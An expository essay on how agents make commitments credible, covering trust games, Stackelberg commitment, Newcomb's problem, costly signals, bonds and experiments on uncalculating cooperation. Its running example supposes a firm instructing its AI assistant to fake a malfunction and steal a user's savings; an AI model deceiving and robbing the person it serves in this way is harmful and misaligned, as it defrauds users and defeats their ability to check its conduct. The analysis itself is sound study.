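# How an agent can make its commitments checkable: costly signals, early action and simulation

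## The problem of being believed

In game theory and decision theory, a commitment is a present fact about an agent that determines, or makes much more likely, what the agent will do later. It can be a signed contract, a deposit left with a third party, a burned bridge, a settled habit or a line of code. Commitments matter because agents choose partly by predicting what others will do. A bank lends when it expects repayment, and a general holds back when he expects resistance. An agent often benefits when others predict its actions correctly, but it may also benefit from misleading them. Because everyone knows this, an agent's own word about what it will do is weak evidence.

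People have long worked around this problem. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, the economist Thomas Schelling mentioned ancient enemies who exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass and met in public to discourage a massacre.

A committing agent benefits if others believe something about its future action, and a checking agent decides whether to believe it. A commitment is credible when the checking agent has good reason to expect the committing agent to keep it. People, firms, states and computer programs can all fill either role. Unlike the others, a program has a written decision procedure, the rule that turns its situation into an action. A checking agent with access to that procedure can sometimes read it, or run it in advance to see what the program will do, which is called simulation.

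### Alice and Bobble

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, put the problem into a small trust game. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A fictional company, Bobble, offers an AI assistant to manage the money. If Alice hands over her savings and the assistant cooperates, the venture earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble might have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk out, and then nobody gains or loses anything. Bobble and its assistant count as one player, since the assistant does what Bobble has set it to do. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

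| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice's actions are trusting and walking out, and Bobble's are cooperating and defecting. A strategy is either a single action or a set of odds for picking among actions at random. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff given the other player's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

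Only one of the four cells is an equilibrium, the one in which Alice walks out and Bobble would have defected. In each of the others, one player would do better by switching. If Alice trusts and Bobble cooperates, Bobble can raise its payoff from 25 to 150 by defecting. If Alice trusts and Bobble defects, she can cut her loss from 100 to nothing by walking out. If Alice walks out and Bobble would have cooperated, she could gain 25 by trusting it.

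The deal still fails if Bobble can randomise. If Bobble cooperates with probability p, Alice's expected payoff from trusting is 25p − 100(1 − p) = 125p − 100, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. But if there is any chance that Alice trusts, Bobble's best response is to always defect. Alice therefore walks out in every equilibrium, although both players would prefer to get 25 each. If Alice trusted, their payoffs would total 50 whether Bobble cooperated (25 + 25) or defected (150 − 100), so defection would change only how that total is divided.

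Perhaps Bobble is honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* reports the economist Ken Binmore's reply to objections of this kind: if the players care about more than their narrow gain, the payoffs should include what they care about, and the original table was the wrong model. That is the right way to write down the payoffs, but it doesn't help Alice, because she cannot tell which table she is in. Suppose three-quarters of the firms like Bobble would keep faith. Trusting one at random is then worth 125 × 0.75 − 100 to her, an average loss of 6.25, so she still walks out. The honest firms lose their 25 because of the dishonest ones, which gives an honest agent its own reason to want its conduct to be checkable.

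Bobble can tell Alice that it will cooperate, but a Bobble that planned to steal from her could say the same thing just as easily, so the assurance doesn't help her tell which Bobble she is dealing with. Game theorists call such unenforceable assurances cheap talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two arrested robbers who agree to stay silent. Each then confesses, because confessing is better for him whatever his partner does.

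Between people, words count for somewhat more than this. A post on iCog, a site at the University of Sheffield, describes experiments in which promises made players in trust games more trustworthy and led their partners to expect this. The post suggests two reasons: genuine emotion seems hard to fake, and people who break a public promise risk their reputation. That risk means such promises are not quite cheap talk. It is doubtful how much of this applies to an assistant that has no face to read and is sold by a company whose staff Alice has never met.

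### Committing first, in full view

The game is different if Bobble fixes the assistant's instructions before Alice decides and cannot change them afterwards, and if Alice sees them. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed it in 1934. A leader commits to an action, and a follower sees the commitment and plays a best response to it. The leader should therefore judge each action by what it will lead the follower to do.

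If Bobble commits to defecting, Alice walks out and Bobble gets 0. If Bobble commits to cooperating, Alice trusts Bobble because that gets her 25 instead of 0, and Bobble also gets 25. So Bobble commits to cooperating out of self-interest alone. Kovařík and colleagues call this a pure-commitment equilibrium, "pure" because the leader, here Bobble, must commit to a single action rather than a probability for each.

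That restriction matters because a Bobble that could commit to odds might bind itself to cooperate 81 times in 100. Alice would still trust it, for an expected gain of 1.25, and Bobble would expect 48.75. The power to commit mainly benefits the agent that commits, and how much the checking agent gains depends on which commitments are available. Odds are also hard to check, since one trial run of the assistant would show Alice a single outcome, not the 81 in 100 odds.

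Bobble is the leader because Alice knows Bobble's choice before she makes her own, not because Bobble chose first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. If neither learns the other's plan before choosing its own, they are in effect moving simultaneously, even if one chose months earlier. Likewise, if Bobble wrote honest instructions last spring but locked them in a safe where Alice couldn't see them, she faces the original game and walks out.

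### The advantage of fewer options

In the Stackelberg version, Bobble can no longer defect by the time Alice decides, and this makes Bobble better off. It would be strange for an agent acting alone to benefit from losing an option, since it could always ignore an option it did not want. But losing an option can help when a second agent reacts to the options the first still has.

Schelling (1956) built a theory of bargaining on this observation, writing in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's real limit and would not believe him if he announced a lower one. Schelling's advice is for the buyer to make the lower limit real by placing an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits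 $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,500 would then cost him $21,500, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can work out that the buyer will refuse that price, which leaves the seller to take $16,000 or keep the house.

The buyer gains there at the seller's expense, but in the trust game the same device helps both sides. Once Alice has trusted, Bobble gets 125 more by defecting than by cooperating, so an enforceable forfeit of more than 125 would make cooperation its best response. Lawsuits already provide something similar. Schelling noticed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because a firm nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract.

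Where no such institution exists, a deal that both parties want may fail. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise never to inform on him. The kidnapper is in Alice's position, since he would release the man if he could believe him. Both may search desperately for a way to bind the prisoner to his promise. The best Schelling can offer is for the prisoner to confess to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, to commit such an act in front of his captor.

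### Intentions, predictions and promises

In ordinary speech, people don't separate commitment from related ideas such as intention and prediction. An intention is a state of mind that an agent can drop when circumstances change. Bobble's managers may sincerely intend to cooperate today but reconsider when they have the chance to gain $150,000. A prediction is a belief held by the agent doing the checking. Alice might correctly predict from Bobble's record that it will cooperate, even though nothing binds Bobble to do so.

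Promises are harder to classify. According to iCog, the standard philosophical account treats a commitment between people as a relation in which one agent is obligated to another to perform some action, and promising as a way of entering into it. But an obligation concerns what the agent ought to do, and Alice's savings depend on what Bobble will do, so the factual sense of "commitment" is the useful one here. Schelling uses "promise" differently, to mean a commitment made to the other party in the bargain, unlike the house buyer's bet, which the buyer makes with an outsider.

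Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) also distinguishes a threat from a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning. He would want to call them anyway, so he only has to let the trespasser know. If he says he will shoot, he is threatening something he would plainly rather not do when the moment comes, so he needs a commitment to make the trespasser believe him. Bobble's assurance is friendly, but like the threat it needs a commitment, because Bobble would rather defect after receiving Alice's money.

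### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is decision theorists' standard case of an agent whose action someone else foresees. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, includes a restatement by Nozick. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the being has predicted that you will take only the second box, and nothing if it has predicted that you will take both. You choose after the being has made its prediction and either filled the second box or left it empty.

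| | It predicted "second box only" | It predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick set out an argument for each choice. The argument for taking only the second box is that people who do so almost always find $1 million in it, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the expected sums are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and taking one box has the higher expected sum whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. The argument for taking both is that the million is already in the second box or it is not, and in either case taking both yields $1,000 more. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the rest thought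 the conditions were impossible or inconsistent.

One of these readers, Robert Heppe, thought the problem had the same structure as a game in which the person chooses first and the being sees the choice before acting. On that reading, the person is a Stackelberg leader, the being is the follower, and taking one box is the right commitment. Nozick answered that anyone who draws such a parallel must explain why the two cases are really alike, and he offered a parallel that supported taking both boxes. In his example, a man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene for a fatal disease, and the same gene inclines people towards scholarship. The man prefers an academic career, and it would be absurd for him to play baseball instead because ballplayers are less likely to have the gene. His choice is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it. Two-boxers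 think that one-boxers make the same mistake as a man who chooses baseball for that reason.

The disagreement is mostly about what to do once the boxes are filled, and much less about what to do before the prediction. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, generally recommend taking both boxes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that they can also accept that a rational person should prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, because that disposition will prompt the favourable prediction. The agent gets the million if the predictor can read this disposition before filling the boxes. Nozick's parallel fails here, because the man can't change his parentage by cultivating a disposition.

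A passing resolution to take one box would not be enough. Some of Gardner's correspondents planned to decide on one box while the predictor was still looking and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. An agent can also form a commitment without carrying it out in less fanciful settings. Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, is a stranded traveller who must convince a driver that he will pay for the ride once he is safely in town.

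### Binding, observing, checking

*Pre-Commitment*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a useful distinction about Newcomb's problem. A prior commitment secures the million dollars as long as the predictor can read it, and it binds the agent as long as the agent follows through, but either condition can hold without the other.

How binding a commitment is depends on how firmly present facts determine the agent's later action. Schelling pointed out that the seller can get round the house buyer's bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The seller can threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, in which case the third party collects nothing. A commitment is less binding than its wording suggests if someone can renegotiate it or pay to have it lifted.

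A binding commitment can still fail if the other side does not learn of it in time. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and where a buyer and a seller bargain by post. Before either letter arrives, the buyer has committed to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, so there is no sale.

Someone can see a commitment and still be unable to check it. The seller may hold a certified copy of the buyer's bet but not know whether the local courts enforce bets. Alice may have a file that Bobble says is the assistant's source code, but be unable to tell what the program will do with her money or whether it is the program Bobble will run. In some cases, nobody can tell even afterwards whether the commitment was kept. Schelling's examples include a citizen who sells his vote in a secret ballot and a government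 that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Schelling argued that enforcement needs both an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. Bobble's planned theft would defeat the second requirement because the assistant would pretend to malfunction. A forfeit of more than 125 for stealing is worth little to Alice if no court can tell a theft from a breakdown.

An agent can get others to believe its commitments in three main ways, each of which gives them something different to check. The first is to send a costly signal. Schelling thought that talk could not replace moves, because a move can bring visible expense or risk, or narrow the agent's later choices, which gives evidence that talk lacks. The second is to decide so quickly that others infer the agent never weighed the temptation, or so early that they can simulate its decision before making their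 own. The third is to disclose the decision procedure itself. Bobble would do this by sharing part of the assistant's source code, so that Alice could pay a programmer to run the assistant in a sealed test environment before she hands over her savings.

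## Signals that prove intent by their cost

Alice learns nothing from Bobble's assurance because a thief could give the same assurance just as easily. She might learn more from an act that requires a sacrifice a thief would not find worth making. Economists call such an act a costly signal. The standard account of how costly signals work comes from the job market.

### Spence's job market

Employers usually cannot tell how productive an applicant will be until well after hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Workers can buy education, which in this example adds nothing to their productivity. Each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker ½, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer believes that workers with at least y* units are worth 2 and all others are worth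 1, and pays them accordingly. Education short of y* or beyond it doesn't raise a worker's wage, so each worker buys either none or exactly y*.

Education raises the wage by 1 for both groups. It costs the less productive workers y*, so they go without it if y* > 1. It costs the more productive workers y*/2, so they buy it if y* < 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers buy education, and the workers' later performance confirms the employer's original belief. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types of agent behave differently and so reveal their types.

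By the same reasoning, any costly signal works if it costs an insincere agent more than that agent gains from being believed, and costs a sincere agent no more than the sincere agent gains. In Spence's example both groups gain the same amount, so their costs have to differ. If the signal costs everyone the same amount k, it works only when sincere agents gain at least k from being believed and insincere agents gain less than k.

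A signal can meet this condition and still be wasteful. If half the workers belong to each group, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone the average, 1.5. In the separating equilibrium, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive get 2 minus at least ½ for their education, so everyone is worse off. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the more productive workers' education costs without giving the employer any new information.

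Spence also found equilibria in which education reveals nothing about productivity. If the employer pays 1 to anyone with less than 0.4 units of education and 1.5 to everyone else, both groups get 0.4 units because the extra pay exceeds the cost. The employer still hires from a mix of both groups, so a job requirement can persist without sorting anyone. Education also fails to separate the groups if it is available only in the wrong amounts. If workers could get only one unit or three, one unit would not set the more productive group apart, and three would cost that group more than the extra pay.

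### Burned money and bonds

Suppose that some firms like Bobble are honest and others steal, and that a firm can publicly burn money before Alice decides whether to trust it. Being trusted is worth $25,000 to an honest firm and $150,000 to a thief. To prove that a firm is honest, the amount burned would have to be more than $150,000 to deter thieves, but no more than $25,000 for an honest firm to be willing to burn it, which is impossible. If an honest firm burned $20,000, a thief could easily match it. Only a thief could profit from burning $100,000, so Alice should, if anything, take that as a bad sign.

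A signal could work if it cost a thief more than 150 and an honest firm at most 25. Burning money could also work if the honest firm expects to gain more from Alice's trust than the thief does. If an honest firm expects to earn 25 a year from Alice for ten years, her trust is worth 250 to it, so it could burn 200 and still profit, while a thief who plans to take 150 at once would lose money. But a patient thief would still profit, because it could behave well for nine years and steal in the tenth, for a total of 375.

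A bond is far more effective. Bobble deposits a sum b with a third party, who returns it if the assistant cooperates and keeps it if the assistant steals. Stealing then earns Bobble only 150 − b, so the bond must exceed 125 to make cooperation more profitable. Alice may also worry about a firm whose assistant will steal whatever the incentives, perhaps because nobody can change its instructions. With a bond of 130, such a firm would still make 20, so only a bond above 150 would deter it.

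If the third party never makes mistakes, an honest firm always gets its bond back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. That assumption is optimistic when a thief plans to fake a malfunction. Suppose the third party keeps the bond after half of all thefts, but also after 5 per cent of honest dealings, because a real breakdown can look like theft. With a bond of 300, honesty is worth 25 − 15 = 10 on average and theft is worth 150 − 150 = 0, so the bond still works. If honest firms lose the bond 10 per cent of the time, no bond works. It would have to exceed 312.5 to make theft the worse choice, and an honest firm would then expect to lose more than the 25 it earns. In general, a bond can work only if a thief is more than six times as likely as an honest firm to lose it, the same factor of six as before.

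So the size of a cost matters less than how it is distributed. Bobble could burn $140,000 without reassuring Alice, but a $130,000 deposit that it expects to get back gives it a reason to behave.

In *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and Santos (2012) asked whether a similar arrangement could spread through a population of 100 agents who imitate their more successful neighbours. The agents play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the victim loses 1. Some agents pay 0.05 to propose a deal first, and they refuse to play with anyone who turns it down. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer 4. In the long run, the population spends 77 per cent of its time with everyone proposing deals and 19 per cent with everyone refusing deals and defecting. Agents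 who accept deals in order to break them prevail only 2 per cent of the time. With these payoffs, a penalty of about 1.04 is enough to give the proposers an edge over the deal-breakers.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Political scientists call these two devices sinking costs and tying hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, considered a leader who wants a rival state to believe a threat. The leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or tie hands by making a public vow that voters will punish him for abandoning. Burned money is a pure sunk cost, while a bond ties hands because a firm that keeps its word loses nothing.

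In equilibrium in Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never incur or create costs and then give way when challenged. If a modest signal were enough to deter the rival, irresolute leaders would send it as well, and the rival would stop believing it. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who makes a vow loses nothing if the rival backs down, whereas money spent on mobilising is gone either way. But a vow also commits some leaders to fight who would otherwise have yielded, so if a determined rival challenges them anyway, the result is a war that a sunk cost would not have caused.

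Few real signals only impose a cost. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also makes fighting more attractive by raising the chance of winning. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) models both effects together and finds that bluffing is possible in equilibrium. A dissertation, *Signaling or Safeguarding*, disputes the ranking of the two devices on similar grounds. Spending on mobilisation leaves a state better prepared if deterrence fails, and when the model includes that benefit, it can be a better choice than tying hands.

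*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) argues that the usual two mechanisms cover only half the possibilities. An agent can incur a cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the agent follows through. A government that builds a nuclear base abroad sinks the cost of construction, but it also commits to years of upkeep, which Quek calls an installment cost. An agent incurs a reducible cost now and recovers it by following through. For example, someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable with their bags already packed, because part of the work of leaving is done. Bobble's deposit is also a reducible cost, although it gives Bobble the same reason to cooperate as a fine payable after a theft.

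### Burning money to reveal a plan

Some game theorists have argued that burning money can reveal which of several plans a player has in mind, even though it cannot help Alice distinguish an honest firm from a thief. Eric van Damme made the argument in 1989, and Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel developed it in 1992. Suppose Carla and David want to spend the evening together but cannot talk beforehand. If they both go to a concert, Carla gets 3 and David gets 1. If they both go to a football match, Carla gets 1 and David gets 3. If they go to different places, both get 0. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

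Now suppose Carla can publicly burn 1 unit of money before they set out. If she burns it and goes to the match, she gets at most 0, and she would always do at least as well by keeping the money and going to the concert. So if David sees her burn it, he should expect her at the concert and join her there, which leaves her with 2. If she does not burn it, she must be hoping for more than the 2 she could get by burning it, and the match could give her only 1, so David should again expect her at the concert. Carla therefore gets her full 3 without burning anything, because she had the option to burn it. Reading an agent's earlier choice as evidence of its next one is called forward induction.

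Many people doubt this argument. Carla's advantage depends on David seeing burning money as part of a plan, but by the argument's own logic she never burns any, so if he saw her do it, he would have reason to think she was confused. If David can burn money too, the same argument equally supports meeting at the match. People can also burn money before almost any encounter, and it is hard to believe that others draw conclusions when they don't.

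Even if the argument is sound, it does not help Alice. Forward induction can pick out one of several plans that a player would have reason to carry out, but Bobble has no reason to cooperate once Alice has trusted it. If Bobble burns 20, Alice can infer that it expects to be trusted and that it will then steal, because stealing leaves it with 130 instead of 5.

### Handicaps and honest signals in animals

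In biology, Amotz Zahavi proposed a theory of costly signals in 1975. He argued that features such as the peacock's tail are reliable signs of quality because only a strong male can survive the burden of carrying them. Other biologists were sceptical of this idea, which became known as the handicap principle, until Alan Grafen published a mathematical version in 1990. In Grafen's model, males can honestly advertise their quality if a larger ornament harms a weak male more than a strong one, which is close to Spence's condition.

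Honest signals do not have to be costly, though many readers had concluded that they do. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom showed this in 2001 by constructing equilibria in both Grafen's model and a well-known model of chicks begging their parents for food, where the signals are honest and cost the honest animals nothing. An animal stays honest because of what it would lose by cheating, and in equilibrium no animal suffers that loss. A biologist who measures only the cost of honest signals can therefore miss what keeps them honest. They also applied the idea to human language, where words take little effort to produce but people can punish a liar.

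This seems right, and it explains why posting a bond is much better value than burning money. The threat of losing the bond deters cheating, while an honest firm keeps its money. But a bond works only if someone can catch and punish a firm that cheats. Where nobody can, the signal itself may have to be costly.

### Gifts between partners who might leave

Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, studied a setting where a modest gift is a credible signal even though nobody can enforce anything. Two partners each decide whether to stay in a joint project or leave. If both stay, each receives a benefit that only she knows in advance and that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A partner who leaves gets a fixed amount w whatever the other does, and one who stays alone gets nothing. A partner with little to gain may leave for fear that the other will,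 and the other, expecting this, becomes warier too. Once w exceeds ¼, this wariness builds until nobody stays, even in pairs where both would do better by staying together than by leaving.

Quillien then let the partners send each other gifts simultaneously before they decided. A partner who means to leave will collect w whether or not the other trusts her, so she gains nothing from being believed, and even a small cost is enough to stop her from sending a false signal.

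The model has two stable conventions for what a gift means:

- **Conditional commitment.** The giver will stay only if she also receives a gift. This is stable when w is less than 1 − 2√c, where c is the cost of the gift.
- **Unconditional commitment.** The giver will stay whatever the other partner does. This is stable when w is less than (1 − c)/2.

When w = 0.3, nobody stays without gifts. If a gift costs 0.05, partners under the conditional convention give when they value the project at more than about 0.38, and about 38 per cent of pairs stay together. Under the unconditional convention, a gift is worthwhile only if a partner values the project at about 0.67 or more, because she risks being left alone.

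The equations in Quillien's model don't include the benefit to the recipient, so burning the same amount would work as well as giving it. Burned money can work here but not in the trust game because a deserter in Quillien's model only leaves, while a dishonest Bobble needs Alice's trust to rob her. Gifts would be much weaker evidence between partners who could exploit each other.

Quillien also ran simulations in which agents could send free signals. These helped cooperation emerge in populations where everybody walked away. But when w was above ¼, the cooperation did not last. Agents who meant to leave could send the free signals too, so the signals gradually lost their meaning, whereas costly gifts remained much more reliable.

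### How people respond to costly threats

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. They read that Country X was threatening to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

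| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: paid already and lost either way | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: paid later, only if X backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment: paid over time either way | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: paid already, returned if X follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 10 made the threat significantly more credible than a free one for every kind of cost except installments. A cost of 2 helped only when X could get it back. For the other three kinds, the threat was rated slightly less credible at a cost of 2 than at 0, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

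The ratings are less useful for comparing one kind of cost with another. At a cost of 0, all four descriptions amount to the same free threat, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have made a large difference. Tied hands score 0.64 higher than sunk costs at a cost of 10, but the gap is 1.03 at a cost of 0. The raters were also bystanders with nothing to lose if they were wrong.

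*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports earlier experiments in which people played the game themselves. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But the players who received the threats were no more likely to give way to a costly threat than to a free one. Free threats deterred 51 per cent of them online and 56 per cent in a laboratory at MIT. The cost in these games was 2 out of 10, a level that also made no difference in the later survey. The low cost does not fully reconcile the result with the theory, because Quek had chosen the payoffs so that a cost of 2 would be enough to separate the resolute players from the rest.

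Receivers seem to consider what it would cost the sender to follow through. A survey experiment in Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), found that people thought a threat less credible when a past incident suggested that carrying it out would be expensive. This fits the arithmetic of the bond, since a higher cost of keeping a commitment reduces the advantage of keeping it over breaking it.

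Charging for a signal can also deter the people it is meant to help. Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros, in *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, compared free and costly messages in a game where cooperative players do best by coordinating. A costly message was better evidence of cooperation, but fewer players sent one. Because some people keep their promises even when messages are free, the cooperative players coordinated more often and earned more with free messages.

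### What a sunk cost leaves open

An employer looks at an applicant's education to judge how productive the applicant already is, whereas Alice wants to know what Bobble will choose later. If Bobble burns k, it will end up with 25 − k by cooperating or 150 − k by stealing, so stealing still leaves it 125 better off, however large k is. The checking agent can learn from a sunk cost what kind of agent it is dealing with, or how much that agent has at stake, but the agent remains as free as before to break its word.

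People may trust a promise that took effort to make more than the effort justifies. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment in which some promises took more effort to make than others. Recipients trusted the higher-effort promises more often, but the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy. Surprisingly, when asked directly, recipients did not think the higher-effort promises were more likely to be trustworthy either.

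The evidence from a sunk cost can also go out of date. Quillien suggests that partners may need to renew their signals because the temptation to leave can return. Suppose Bobble burned 200 when it expected ten years of business from Alice, and then learns it must close next month. The burned money was good evidence of its prospects at the time, but stealing now brings in 150 and honest service only 25. If Bobble had posted a bond of 130 instead, stealing would net only 20.

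## What a quick decision shows about motives

An agent can also give evidence of how it will act later, without burning money or posting a bond, by agreeing to cooperate before it has worked out what cooperating will require. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees at once makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is, because the question suggests that they would refuse if the paper were too long.

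Someone who asks a colleague for help cannot simulate the colleague's mind in advance, so they have to look for hints about motives, such as how quickly the colleague agrees. Speed is useful for a different reason to an agent that can simulate others, because a short computation takes less work to repeat, whether the motives behind it are good or bad.

### The envelope game

Hoffman and colleagues turned the proofreading example into a game for two players, here called Ella and Omar. Each round has four steps:

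1. Chance sets how much Ella would get by defecting in this round. The temptation is low with probability p and high with probability 1 − p, and a note of it goes into a sealed envelope.
2. Ella decides whether to open the envelope.
3. Ella cooperates or defects.
4. Omar, who has seen both of her choices, continues the game or ends it. If he continues, there is another round with probability w.

When Ella cooperates, she gets a and Omar gets b. When she defects, she gets L if the temptation is low or H if it is high, and Omar gets d, which is negative. Both L and H are larger than a, so Ella gains more in any single round by defecting.

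Suppose a and b are both 1, L is 2, H is 12 and d is −20. The temptation is low nine times in ten, and w is 0.8. If Ella always cooperates and Omar always continues, the game lasts 1/(1 − w) = 5 rounds on average and is worth 5 to each of them. Ella's expected payoffs depend on what makes Omar leave:

| Ella's strategy | Omar leaves if she looks or defects | Omar leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
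| Cooperate without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Look, then cooperate anyway | 1 | 5 |
| Look, and cooperate only if the temptation is low | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Always defect | 3 | 3 |

If Omar leaves whenever Ella looks, she does best by leaving the envelope shut and cooperating. Once she opens it, he will leave whatever she does, so she does best to defect and take the temptation, which averages pL + (1 − p)H = 3. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium when a/(1 − w) is at least pL + (1 − p)H, so the temptation matters only through its average.

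If Omar tolerates looking, Ella reads the note before she chooses. She will resist a high temptation only if a/(1 − w) is at least H, but here a/(1 − w) is 5 and H is 12. Her best plan is to cooperate while the temptation stays low and cheat the first time it is high. Omar loses an average of 1.1 in each round with such a partner (pb + (1 − p)d = 0.9 − 2 = −1.1), so he is right to leave as soon as he sees her look.

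The argument depends on that loss. If Omar lost 5 instead of 20 when Ella defected, he would gain 0.4 a round on average from a partner who looked, and he would have no reason to drop her. With the original numbers, the high temptation has to come up in more than about 5 per cent of rounds, or Omar would put up with looking, and in no more than 30 per cent, or Ella would do better to defect at once.

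Omar gets 5 from an Ella who never looks, whether or not he watches the envelope, so it is unclear why he would watch it. Hoffman and colleagues answer that even a small chance of her looking makes watching worthwhile. The game also always has an equilibrium in which Ella always defects and Omar always leaves. When they simulated populations learning the game from 10,000 random starting points for each of 50 values of a, some populations settled on this equilibrium and others on cooperating without looking. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, extended the idea to people who interact only once, where not looking makes someone a more attractive partner.

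An agent that would cooperate however much it could gain by cheating loses little by leaving the envelope shut, because it has no use for the note. An opportunist that leaves it shut gives up the chance to cheat when the gain is largest, so the signal meets Spence's condition. But the signal works only if the gain from cheating varies and the agent does not yet know it. Bobble's extra gain from stealing is always $125,000, and everybody knows this before Alice decides. Bobble therefore has no envelope to leave shut, and Alice would learn very little from an instant promise to cooperate.

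### Helping without checking the cost

In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people signal that they are trustworthy by cooperating without calculating the cost, and whether observers respond to that signal. One experiment let participants choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them, and the other measured how long they spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. People who cooperated this way were more trustworthy than those who calculated first, and observers trusted them more.

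Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the first experiment with 1,306 pairs of adults in the UK. One member of each pair, the potential helper, had 10p and could spend part of it to help a stranger whom someone else had cheated. Helping could cost anything from nothing to the full 10p, and the potential helper could check the cost before deciding. The other member then decided how much of their own 10p to entrust to the potential helper. In half the pairs, they could base this amount on whether the potential helper had checked the cost. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the potential helper chose what share of the tripled sum to give back.

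| What the first person did | Share of the 10p entrusted to them | Share they gave back |
|---|---|---|
| Helped without checking the cost | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Helped after checking | 60.6% | 43.5% |
| Refused after checking | 29.8% | 21.3% |
| Refused without checking | 28.8% | 15.7% |

Here, helpers who had not checked deserved more trust than they got. They gave back 5.2 percentage points more than helpers who had checked, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation that is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The people deciding whether to trust them sent them only 2.8 points more, which could easily be chance, although the gap was 5.6 points (p = 0.04) among those who had understood the rules best.

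Whether someone had helped at all was much stronger evidence than whether they had checked the cost. Because the money tripled, each penny sent to a helper brought back about 1.46p if the helper had not checked and 1.31p if they had. A penny sent to someone who had refused to help brought back 0.64p at best. An observer interested only in the average return should therefore have trusted every helper and no refuser, regardless of whether they had checked.

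People also checked less often when their partner could find out (69 per cent) than when nobody would know whether they had checked (78 per cent). Engeler and Raihani's figures for what people gave back combine both groups. Some people evidently avoid checking for the sake of appearances, so the combined figures may overstate how much an agent learns by observing somebody who knows it is watching.

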